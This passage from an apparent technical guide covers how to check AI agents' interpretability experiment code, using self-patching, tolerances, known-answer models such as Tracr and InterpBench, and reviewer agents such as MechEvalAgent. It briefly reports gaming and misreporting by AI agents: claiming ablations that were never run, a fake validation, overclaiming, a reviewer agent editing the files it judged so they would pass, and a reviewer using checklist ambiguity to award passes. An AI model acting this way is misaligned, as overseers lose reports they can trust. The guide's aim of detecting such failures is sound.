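Some experiments can't meet the first condition. *CRAFT* (2026) studies medical image-and-text models with prompts that may differ in length. It patches only eight tokens around the answer because replacing the whole sequence can misalign the tokens. An agent with such prompts can still run a full patch on one pair of equal length, but this doesn't test the code that aligns unequal prompts.

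The checks should also compare logits from a single pass, with the key-value cache off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches models in bfloat16 and then lets them generate up to 4,096 tokens. Over that many tokens, a rounding difference could change one token and all the text after it. Kim and colleagues found a difference of 0.000185 between cached and uncached runs of a correct model.

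When the conditions hold, the difference is often exactly zero, as in Kim and colleagues' eight models. An agent should therefore test for exact equality first and look for the cause of any difference. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that correct code can still fail this test because the order of additions affects rounding. The same prompt can give slightly different numbers alone and in a batch, or on a CPU and a GPU. An optional setting called TF32 can also change the results, because it speeds up multiplication by using only the first ten bits of each number's fraction.

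Where some rounding is unavoidable, the code needs a tolerance. The function `assert_close`, which PyTorch's *torch.testing* describes, accepts two numbers if

$$|\text{actual} - \text{expected}| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |\text{expected}|$$

The default for atol is 0.00001, and the default for rtol depends on the precision. For a logit of 15, the results are very different:

| Precision | Default rtol | Accepted error in a logit of 15 | Possible error in E, with a gap of 4.0 |
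|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0000013 | 0.00003 | 0.000015 |
| bfloat16 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that the "Paris" and "Berlin" logits have errors in opposite directions. With the bfloat16 default, a self-patch could show an effect of 12% and still pass. The 32-bit default can be too strict when the runs use different code. The program in *Deneb-Vritra* rewrites the model's attention function, and its logits differ from the original's by up to 0.00006. The default would reject a difference of that size for any logit below about 38.

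A better tolerance is based on the experiment's own noise and the smallest effect worth reporting. To measure the noise, the agent runs the unpatched prompt several times, alone and in a batch, and records the largest difference. Suppose this difference is 0.0001 logits and the smallest effect worth reporting is E = 0.05, which is 0.2 logits when the gap is 4.0. A tolerance of 0.001 logits is then ten times the noise and 1/200 of the effect. If the noise is too close to the effect to set a tolerance between them, the experiment needs higher precision.

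The comparison must also reject NaN, the value that programs return for an undefined result. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that in earlier versions of its code, two sets of hooks could trigger each other and silently produce NaN. A check such as `if difference > tolerance: raise` never raises an error on NaN, because `>` comparisons with NaN are always false. PyTorch's `assert_close` treats NaN as a mismatch by default.

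### Which errors do the checks catch?

The entries in this table come from the reasoning above, not from a published test. They assume that the agent runs several prompts at once, does new reference runs with no leftover hooks, and compares the logits, the experiment's own metric, and E.

| Error | Self-patch | Full patch | Later positions | Earlier layers | Read-back | Scale 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
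| **Hook** | | | | | | |
| Hook changes nothing | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Old hook still ablates a head in an earlier layer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cache and hook both one layer too early | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Position** | | | | | | |
| Start token in the cached run only | yes | yes (crash) | no | no | yes | no |
| Answer read from padding on the right | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
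| Same wrong token throughout | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Cache** | | | | | | |
| Activations stored one layer before the hook | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Cache file from another prompt | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Clean and corrupted caches passed in the wrong order | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| **Shape** | | | | | | |
| Only the first prompt in the batch patched | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
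| First prompt's vector written into every prompt | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Every score subtracted from every other | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Baseline** | | | | | | |
| Corrupted score from other prompts | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The scale check misses a hook that does nothing, because the runs at scales 0 and 1 and the agent's "ordinary patch" run all match the unpatched run. Requiring the runs at 0 and 1 to differ catches this bug when the patch should have an effect.

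Every check compares one part of the code with another, so it can't find a mistake that all the parts share. Suppose the agent forgets the start token and sets `pos = 3`, the index of "of", throughout the code. The self-patch puts the vector for "of" back where it came from. The full patch replaces every position, so `pos` doesn't matter. Patching everything after "of" leaves the output at "of" unchanged, and the earlier layers stay the same. The read-back hook reads index 3 and finds the right vector there, and both ends of the scale agree. The code passes all six checks, and the agent still reports E = 0 for the country's token.

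Patching the country's token before the first layer must give E = 1, so the result of 0 at index 3 exposes this error. The agent can use this test whenever two prompts differ in a single token.

Zavattari and colleagues built a similar test into their prompts by using pairs that were identical up to a certain token. At the last shared token the activations had to match exactly, so a probe that could tell the two prompts in a pair apart there would have revealed a bug. In Zhou's study, a probe sorted images into four emotions using the last token of the prompt. Because that token was always the same, the probe had to score at chance at layer 0, and it did, with 25%. At the next token, the first of the model's answer, it scored 66% at layer 0 because that token contains the answer. Reading this token by mistake would have made it seem that the model recognises emotions from layer 0.

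Other shared mistakes leave no such trace. Zavattari and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features. It had been trained on a model's raw activations, but their library adjusted the model's weights, which changed the activations the autoencoder received. The reconstruction error was nearly the same with the bug (8.65) as without it (8.58), because the error measure didn't suit their paired prompts. They found the bug only by reading the code. The six checks would have passed, since every run used the same adjusted model.

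### Controls with an expected answer

Other interventions have results that are likely but not guaranteed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises combining patching with controls that patch unrelated states. If such a control works as well as the real patch, the effect isn't specific to the hypothesis and may come from a bug in the code.

The simplest control adds a random vector of the same length as the real one, since a longer vector would disturb the model more. Zhou's "fear" direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random direction of equal length had no significant effect. Zavattari and colleagues found a direction that stopped 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions, depending on the model, but random directions stopped at most one in 74.

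These results are good evidence that the code used the intended vector, but a random direction is a weak baseline. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates, its cosine with any chosen direction is typically only about 0.04, so it overlaps little with whatever direction the model uses. It may also push the activation to values that never occur when the model runs normally.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, is meant to flag such unusual activations, by default those more than 2 standard deviations from the average. If the library applies its formula to a whole vector of 768 roughly normal coordinates, an ordinary activation would score about 28 and be flagged. Running the code on unpatched activations would show whether that happens.

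An effect of exactly zero can also be a warning. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), steering had no effect in two of seven runs. The zeros disappeared once the steering strength was proportional to the size of each model's activations. But at the new strengths some models mostly produced meaningless repetition, so the effect could be damage to the model. Comparing logits with and without steering would show whether a weak edit had been applied, even if it was too small to change any answer.

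Activations from other prompts are a stricter control, because the model actually produces them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches in activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different random tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. The paper also patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed circuit, and attributes the effect to the circuit only if the real patch beats both controls.

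The expected value of such a control can be nonzero. In the Paris/Berlin example, an early patch from "The capital of Japan is" should make the model favour Tokyo. If that patch leaves Paris and Berlin equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and E is 0.25, so a real patch with E = 0.3 is barely above the control. If the Japan patch gives E = 1, the code is probably loading the activations for France regardless of the source prompt.

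In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, a control exposed a suspicious result. Patching StableLM-2 restored about 100% of the effect at every layer, even the earliest, and 138% on control questions. A full patch of the residual stream would also restore the whole effect at every layer. The paper left StableLM-2 out of its causal conclusion.

Controls help show that an effect is specific, but they don't establish the mechanism behind it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal claims from patching also rest on assumptions, such as that the patch doesn't activate normally dormant pathways. They reviewed 30 interpretability papers, mainly by title and abstract, and found none with a section dedicated to such assumptions.

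One random draw says little about what chance can produce. *Readable, Faithful, Used* drew a single control head and kept it for the whole run, while Zhou's larger audit used 20 draws for each type of control. Zhou calculates the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as strong as the real effect}}{1 + \text{number of draws}}$$

With 20 control draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and a single control that matches the real effect raises the p-value to about 9.5%. With 99 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1%.

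The draws must also repeat any selection the agent made. If an agent tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reports the strongest, comparing that head with one random head is unfair, because the best of 144 useless heads would probably beat a random head too. Zhou's strictest control shuffles the data labels and reruns the whole selection, including the choice of how many neurons to keep. An agent could do the same by shuffling which prompts count as "France" and "Germany", searching all 144 heads again, and comparing the strongest head from each search on new prompts.

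## Can the whole experiment be tried on a mechanism that is already known?

An experiment that used the wrong token index throughout passed all six sanity checks, because each check only compares one part of the code with another. A known-answer check compares the experiment's results with a reference from outside the code. The agent runs its whole experiment on a network whose mechanism is already established, changing only the model, the prompts and the expected numbers. If the result is wrong, the agent has to find out why before anyone trusts its results on another network.

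The code must also find no effect for components outside the known circuit. If a hook replaces the residual stream when it should replace an MLP's output, nearly every early component shows a large effect, including the right one. A hook that does nothing shows no effect for any component, which is the correct result for those outside the circuit. The test therefore needs components from both inside and outside the circuit to expose both mistakes.

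### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most exact known answers come from networks that nobody trained. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language for computations that a transformer can carry out. This one computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far, the task that HyVE studied:

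```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation on a single position into an MLP and each operation that combines positions into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers and writes the weight matrices. Every variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream. The stream for this program has 14 coordinates, of which 12 hold the inputs, one holds `is_x` and one holds the fraction. The MLP in layer 0 writes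 `is_x`, and a head in layer 1 averages it to get the fraction. The attention in layer 0 and the MLP in layer 1 do nothing.

A compiled model may be too easy to interpret to test experiment code well. Most of its weights and activations are zero, so ablating an idle component changes nothing whether or not the hook works. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to recover programs from the weights of Tracr models. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. An agent that inspects the weights might therefore find the right answer without a working patch. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" rather than full validation.

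They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the program no longer described it exactly. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate coordinate for each possible position.

### Training a network to keep the circuit

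Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train more natural weights without losing the known answer. (This is a different Gupta from the one who found the ROME bug.) They start from a Tracr model and create a new transformer with up to four heads per layer. Each Tracr head gets a randomly chosen counterpart in the same layer, and the remaining heads have no role. Training then penalises three things:

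- The new model gives a wrong output.
- Patching a component of the circuit changes the new model's output differently from the way the matching patch changes the Tracr model's output.
- Patching a component outside the circuit changes the output at all.

Components outside the circuit still influenced the answer when the last penalty was left out. The weights of models trained with it also look fairly ordinary. On a measure of how far a model's weights differ from those of a normally trained one, the Tracr version of the "x"-fraction model scored 6.87 and the new version scored 0.16.

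In the new "x"-fraction model, patching either circuit component shifted the output by at least 0.05 in every test. Patching any component outside the circuit did so in at most 9% of tests. A correct patching experiment should reproduce this difference.

The contrast also held when Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its average, but it broke down when they set components to zero. Zeroing one attention head outside the circuit changed the output in about 43% of tests. In a similar task with opening and closing brackets, zeroing some outside components changed the output every time. When they replaced everything outside the "x"-fraction circuit with averages at once, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, though 84% stayed within 0.25. An agent that tested the correct circuit this way, with correct code and the 0.05 tolerance, would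 report that the circuit had failed completely.

### What each component does in the running example

AgenticInterpBench, the benchmark behind HyVE's scores, adds a description of each component's job. Khan and colleagues looked up the Tracr component that each trained component corresponds to, traced it back to a variable in the RASP program, and recorded what the variable does. They also gave each component one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for one that combines several positions into one value, or "mapper" for one that transforms the value at each position separately.

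Those labels are a poor test of an agent's code, and the numbers the code produces are a much better one. In the benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLPs are mappers and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would label 64% correctly without running anything, not far below HyVE's 67% to 79%.

In the "x"-fraction model, the MLP in layer 0 detects "x" and head 2 in layer 1 computes the average. HyVE first compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were at most 0.07 from each other. HyVE then replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output for "c".

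For the input "c x a", the model should return 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If the MLP is the only source of information about which tokens are "x", the patched model should behave as if the input were "c c a" and return 0, 0 and 0. HyVE's normalised effect of about 0.97 would mean here that the model's output at "x" falls from 0.5 to 0.015, 97% of the way to 0. The agent can also patch in the other direction, by writing the MLP's output for "x" at another letter.

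The next table is a hypothetical example, not taken from the paper. It shows what the model would return if the agent patched the wrong position, assuming for simplicity that a correct patch has its full effect. The start token is at index 0, so the middle letter is at index 2.

| Position patched | Removing "x" from "c x a" | Inserting "x" into "c c a" |
|---|---|---|
| Index 2, as intended | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
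| Index 1, start token forgotten | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Index 3, start token counted twice | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3 |

Removing "x" exposes both mistakes. The output doesn't change, so E is 0 instead of the known answer, 0.97, and the agent knows the code is wrong. On an unfamiliar model, the agent would have reported that the MLP doesn't detect "x".

Inserting "x" is a weaker test. The final output is 1/3 in all three rows, because the head averages over every letter regardless of where the "x" is. An agent that compared only the final output would get E = 1 from faulty code and conclude that its positions were right. It has to compare the outputs at all three letters.

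A wrong head index would also give a clear failure. The averaging head is head 0 in the Tracr model but head 2 in the trained one. If the agent patched head 0 in the trained model too, it would find almost no effect and report that attention in layer 1 plays no part in the task. There is good reason to test on several models, because code that always patches head 0 would still be right by luck in about one model in four, if every layer has four heads and the circuit uses one of them.

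InterpBench provides a known answer only at the level of whole heads and MLPs. Khan and colleagues infer from the RASP program that the averaging head attends equally to all earlier letters. But InterpBench's training constrains only the whole head's contribution, so the trained head may use a different attention pattern that gives the same result. The Tracr model is a better test for code that reads attention patterns, because the compiler sets the pattern.

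### Published circuits in natural models

Researchers have also worked out circuits in ordinary language models. The best known is the GPT-2 Small name circuit that Miller and colleagues re-tested. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10) then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end.

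An agent can check whether its own code picks out these heads. On three prompts, the agent built by Haklay and colleagues measured attention of 0.81 to 0.87 from head 9 in layer 9 to the correct name. Their tool leaves out the start token and rescales the remaining weights, so correct code that keeps the start token could give lower numbers.

The known answer is less clear-cut for GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit than for an artificial model. Gupta and colleagues patched the model's components one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts. Patching a component in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had more effect than some inside. Patching the layer 0 MLP, which the original researchers didn't study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. An agent with correct code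 could therefore easily find components that don't match the published circuit.

Published descriptions can also be oversimplified. In a March 2026 study, Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, the components of six published circuits and asked it to explain them. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. Some disagreements were due to flaws in the published explanations. One head in the model Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

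They found the same problem in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original paper describes 40 heads in Llama-7B as fetching the right object. Across 500 examples, individual heads attended most to the right object between 2% and 90% of the time, and only 12 did so more than half the time. A head can contribute to a task without doing it alone, so the label may still fit the group. But if an agent's code returns 42% for a "previous-token head", the agent can't tell from the published label whether the cause is an off-by-one error or the head itself.

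### When the agent already knows the answer

Another drawback of a famous circuit is that the agent's training data may have described it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, without giving it tools or web access. It named at least 16 of the 18 heads on their list, with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall part of the circuit. While working on the task, the agent never said that it recognised the circuit, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed its prior knowledge.

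For the box-tracking circuit, by contrast, Claude said every time that it didn't know the findings. It still often guessed an outline that broadly agreed with them, because there are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box.

To see whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version:

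$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{true result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

An agent working purely from memory would do equally well at any α. The agent's accuracy on IOI fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so memory can't explain all of its performance. Below 0.7 it barely changed, which is harder to interpret. At α = 0.6, a head that gives 0.87 of its attention to "Mary" would appear to give about 0.35 to that name and about 0.52 to some random word. Over ten prompts the right name would still recur while the random word kept changing, so the agent could have either recovered the pattern from the data or remembered it.

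A test of code can avoid most of this problem, because the agent's memory can supply an explanation but doesn't change what a patching function returns. A separate program should therefore compare the code's numbers with the reference and ignore the agent's written conclusion. An agent that knows the target could still adjust its code until the numbers match. To guard against this, the person running the test can let the agent debug on some models and then run the final code once on others.

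Shuffling the heads would also help. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. Someone could move head 9 of layer 9 to position 4 without changing any of GPT-2 Small's predictions. An agent that relied on memory would then name the wrong head, as would code that used a head number copied from the paper.

Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their benchmark because of the risk of memorisation. But InterpBench's models and labels are public, and the "x"-fraction program is the main example in the Tracr paper, so newer agents may have memorised those answers too. A newly written RASP program avoids this risk. Training an InterpBench model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

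### Swapping components instead of checking labels

Because published explanations are unreliable references, Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need them. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that decide where a head attends, and separately the weights that decide what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

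$$d(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{write}}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the swap changes the model's next-token probabilities. The agent's grouping of heads then receives a score between -1 and 1, which is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to other groups.

The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between -0.28 and -0.18. The agent's groupings averaged between -0.13 and 0.07, depending on the task. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones. In the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship between score and agreement.

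This measure can't replace a known-answer check. It scores only how the agent groups heads, not what the agent says they do, so calling all the name movers "previous-token heads" would leave the score unchanged. The swapping code can also have bugs. If the swap were never applied to the model, every distance would be 0 and all heads would look interchangeable.

### Do small models test the code that large models need?

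An obvious objection is that code can work on a two-layer toy and fail on a real language model. Several of the silent errors described earlier would indeed escape:

| Mistake | Why a small artificial model can miss it |
|---|---|
| Patch written to a copy by `output.float()` | The call makes no copy if the model uses 32-bit numbers |
| Wrong token of a name that splits into several | Each symbol is one token |
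| Last hidden state normalised twice | Tracr's models have no normalisation |
| `output[0]` selects the first prompt | The bug depends on Hugging Face's layers, and InterpBench's models load through TransformerLens |
| Index changes meaning during text generation | The experiment runs each input once |

The known model may also require a different metric from the real experiment. The "x"-fraction model outputs a number, so it can't test code that computes a logit difference. Fourteen of InterpBench's 16 main tasks are classification tasks, such as spotting spam words, and an agent that needs logits should use one of those.

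An agent's correct code can also fail a test on a small model. The compiled models in the Tracr paper let tokens attend in both directions, so a correct patch may change earlier positions. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their trained models were very small, which may be why a method that estimates patching effects from gradients did badly on them.

Gupta and colleagues defend small models as a worst-case test, since a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give reliable results in a large one. Apart from such false alarms, a failure is therefore more informative than a pass. The earlier calculation can show how much more reliable a positive result is after a pass. In it, 100 of 1,000 experiments had a bug that always produced an effect, and 59% of the positive results were right. If a known-answer check on a small model caught 70 of the faulty experiments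 and passed all the sound ones, 210 positive results would remain, and 150 of them (71%) would be right. A check that caught every bug would raise this to 80%.

Testing on a known circuit in a large model checks more of the code. The circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers includes a backup, head 1 in layer 16, which carries the third number. Khan and colleagues report that ablating this head alone doesn't lower accuracy, but ablating it together with heads 3 and 31 in layer 15 lowers accuracy more than ablating those two alone. Correct code has to reproduce both results. A hook that does nothing would reproduce only the first, and so would a loop whose hooks all ablate head 1.

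This answer is less certain than one from a compiled model. Khan and colleagues worked out the heads' roles by running their own interventions on a circuit that other researchers had published, so a bug in their code could have introduced errors into the reference answer. If an agent's code passes on a compiled model but disagrees with their results on Llama, either the agent's code or their results could be wrong.

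## Can a second agent find what the first one missed?

A known-answer check needs a network that someone already understands, but agents mostly study networks that nobody understands. For those networks, someone has to check the project itself. The researchers who reviewed interpretability projects for Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours on each, including rerunning the code. A second agent is faster, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

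Bai and colleagues had their reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, judge 30 projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate a published result. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers.

### How MechEvalAgent reviews a project

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and works in notebooks through Goodfire's Scribe. It divides the review among several agents, which fill in a checklist of pass-or-fail items:

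- **Coherence.** The code should follow the plan, and the conclusions should match the recorded results. Effects should be clearly larger than trivial, and the project should report its uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility.** Each block of code should run and compute what the project describes. One item names indexing, metric formulas and patching logic, which are common places for silent errors. An agent then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report, and another agent checks that the numbers agree within 5%.
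- **Generalizability.** An agent gets up to three attempts to find another model or new data on which it can test the finding.

Each review ran three times, and an item failed if it failed in any run. Three human experts also ran the code and filled in the same checklists. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. It usually reviewed an agent's project in under 30 minutes and a human repository in about an hour.

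The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 more, so it missed 20 that people caught. A method that ecologists use to count animals gives a rough idea of how many problems both missed. If the two searches were independent and all 138 problems were real, the total would be about

$$N \approx \frac{118 \times 87}{67} \approx 153$$

where 118 is the number that MechEvalAgent found. That leaves about 15 that nobody found. The true number is higher if people and agents tend to overlook the same problems.

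Bai and colleagues also tested two weaker reviewers, one that saw only the final report and one that could read all the files but couldn't run anything. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, partly because they failed too many items. A reviewer without the code can also be too generous. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that papers by three coding agents all scored lower when the reviewer could see the code and results as well as the text. In that study, 77% of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, didn't match their own files.

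### Code errors and overclaiming

MechEvalAgent and the experts found two kinds of problems. In some projects, the code did something different from what the report described. In others, the code may have been fine, but the conclusion contradicted the code's output.

| Project | Problem | Type | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing acronyms | Correlation computed on the first 20 examples only | Code error | MechEvalAgent |
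| A task like indirect object identification | "Validation" that never ran the model | Code error | MechEvalAgent |
| Following instructions in several languages | A neuron's score of +0.13 came from one task, not the average over all of them | Misreported result | People |
| Indirect object identification | "Strongly supports" written about a circuit that kept -4.2% of performance | Overclaiming | Both |
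| Unanswerable questions | Removing the circuit mattered 0.73 times as much as removing a random one | Overclaiming | Both, but people gave less detail |

In the acronym project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but didn't mention that its code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`). When MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset, it got 0.72, and the mismatch appeared in all three of its runs. The human experts didn't notice the shortcut, which had made the circuit look slightly worse but could just as easily have made it look better.

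The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the false validation. The code checked whether each component of the proposed circuit was in the list of components the agent could choose from, so any circuit built from that list would pass. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier blog post about the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) report that agents also claimed to have run ablations that weren't in their code.

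The -4.2% result is harder to classify. The agent's code divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, so a negative value means that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on average. The published circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference. The agent may have chosen the wrong components, or its ablation code may have had a bug, such as removing the circuit and keeping everything else. MechEvalAgent pointed out that the number contradicted the conclusion, but it didn't identify the cause. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent reproduced the published conclusion from its training data.

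The 0.73 is also ambiguous. The proposed circuit may have been unimportant, or the random components may have been an unfair control, as the early heads were in the GPT-2 induction experiment. A reader can spot an overclaim by comparing the report with its numbers, but needs the code to work out why the numbers look wrong.

Running the code can also clear an agent of blame. In a project about uncertainty, the experts criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load. That explains the choice, but the fallback is risky because the same script could use different models on different computers without raising an error.

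### What the failure rates mean

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. But a project could fail even if its conclusions were correct, because a package was missing or one block of code repeated another. In one human repository, for example, a notebook wouldn't open because its file lacked closing brackets. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on only 30% to 40% of their judgments about repeated code.

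Overall, the human repositories passed 78.9% of items, only slightly more than the agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). Among the items relevant to false effects, the largest difference was in reporting uncertainty, which six of the ten human repositories passed and none of the 20 agent projects did.

Only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts had co-written the paper, so they were judging their own system. They gave MechEvalAgent's explanations an average rating above 4.7 out of 5. Nobody had planted errors in the projects, so the results can't show what share of silent errors MechEvalAgent catches. One of the human-written repositories was the code for ROME, which mixed two versions of a key when it was published. Bai and colleagues don't report whether MechEvalAgent noticed that bug or whether their copy still had it.

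In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was judging to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Restricting its file access and tracking every change mostly solved the problem, but it still sometimes altered copied code that it was meant to rerun unchanged. If a reviewer corrects a token position while copying, for example, it gets the right result from a program that the first agent never ran. Bai and colleagues also noticed that Claude Code was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass.

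### Running the code again, or writing it again

Rerunning code confirms that it produced the reported numbers but repeats any silent error, such as a forgotten start token. A second agent given only the instruction "patch the residual stream at the country's token" has to find the token itself and may get it right.

Rerunning the code also hides differences between it and the paper. *ReproBridge* (2026), which describes a system that turns papers into guides for reproducing them, gives an example in which a paper lists a learning rate of 0.0001 but its released code uses 0.001. A rerun would use 0.001 again, while a programmer working from the paper would use 0.0001 and might get a different result.

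MechEvalAgent's method falls between the two. Its replicating agent can't see the report but has the original code and a walkthrough of it. The agent found the slice in the acronym project because it followed the instructions instead of copying the loop, which would have given 0.66 again.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) separated the two programs more strictly. One model extracted the methods from a social science paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. A coding agent then wrote the analysis from the methods, the empty tables and the data, without seeing the paper, its code or its results. In an earlier version, agents that could see the results had often copied them.

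In one test, agents tried to reproduce the results of 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The three best agents got the same sign as the original for about 85% to 91% of coefficients. For the best agent, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. When the numbers differed, the cause was usually an incomplete description in the paper and less often a mistake by the agent.

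A mismatch therefore doesn't show which program is wrong. In interpretability, "we patched layer 8" could refer to the residual stream before or after the layer, or to the output of its MLP. Two careful programmers could choose differently and get different effects. A usable description would have to specify the hook point, the token, the start-token setting, the source of the stored activations, the baseline and the metric. It would also have to leave out the result.

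Rewriting also fails often when the experiment is large. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce machine learning papers. The best agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained weights, but only 12% of those without code. The two groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. A single patching experiment is much smaller than a whole paper, and an agent can rewrite it without training a new model.

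### A reviewer of the same model or a different one

Goodfire uses "critic agents" partly because its research agents were too optimistic about their own results. One kind reviews a finished experiment, another watches the work and steps in when the agent takes a shortcut, and a third answers a researcher's questions about a session in progress. In one example of the third, GPT-5 read the record of a Claude Sonnet 4 session and spotted an error in the experiment code. But this is a single success, and Goodfire doesn't report whether a second copy of Claude would have found the error.

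Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two kinds of reviewer on 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. These are the errors that each pair of reviews found:

| Reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

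The mixed pair did clearly better than two Claude reviews, though it still missed 65 errors. It did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, not from combining different models. On code, Claude raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 and found slightly fewer of the planted errors. Song couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output, and a program matched comments to errors.

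A second model can also make the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. The reviewer had to return a final program each time:

| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
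| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. Hidden tests caught the new errors, but an interpretability experiment has no such tests, so a reviewer's rewrite could introduce an error that goes unnoticed. It's safer for the reviewer to describe the suspected error and propose a test that would reveal it.

Newer review agents catch many bugs in ordinary software. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a code change and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. Reviewers had more trouble with bugs that involved distant parts of the code, and some relied on misleading descriptions of what a change did. Both weaknesses matter for experiment code, where a position error may come from a tokenizer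 setting in one file and an index in another, and a comment such as `# position of France` can make the wrong index look right.

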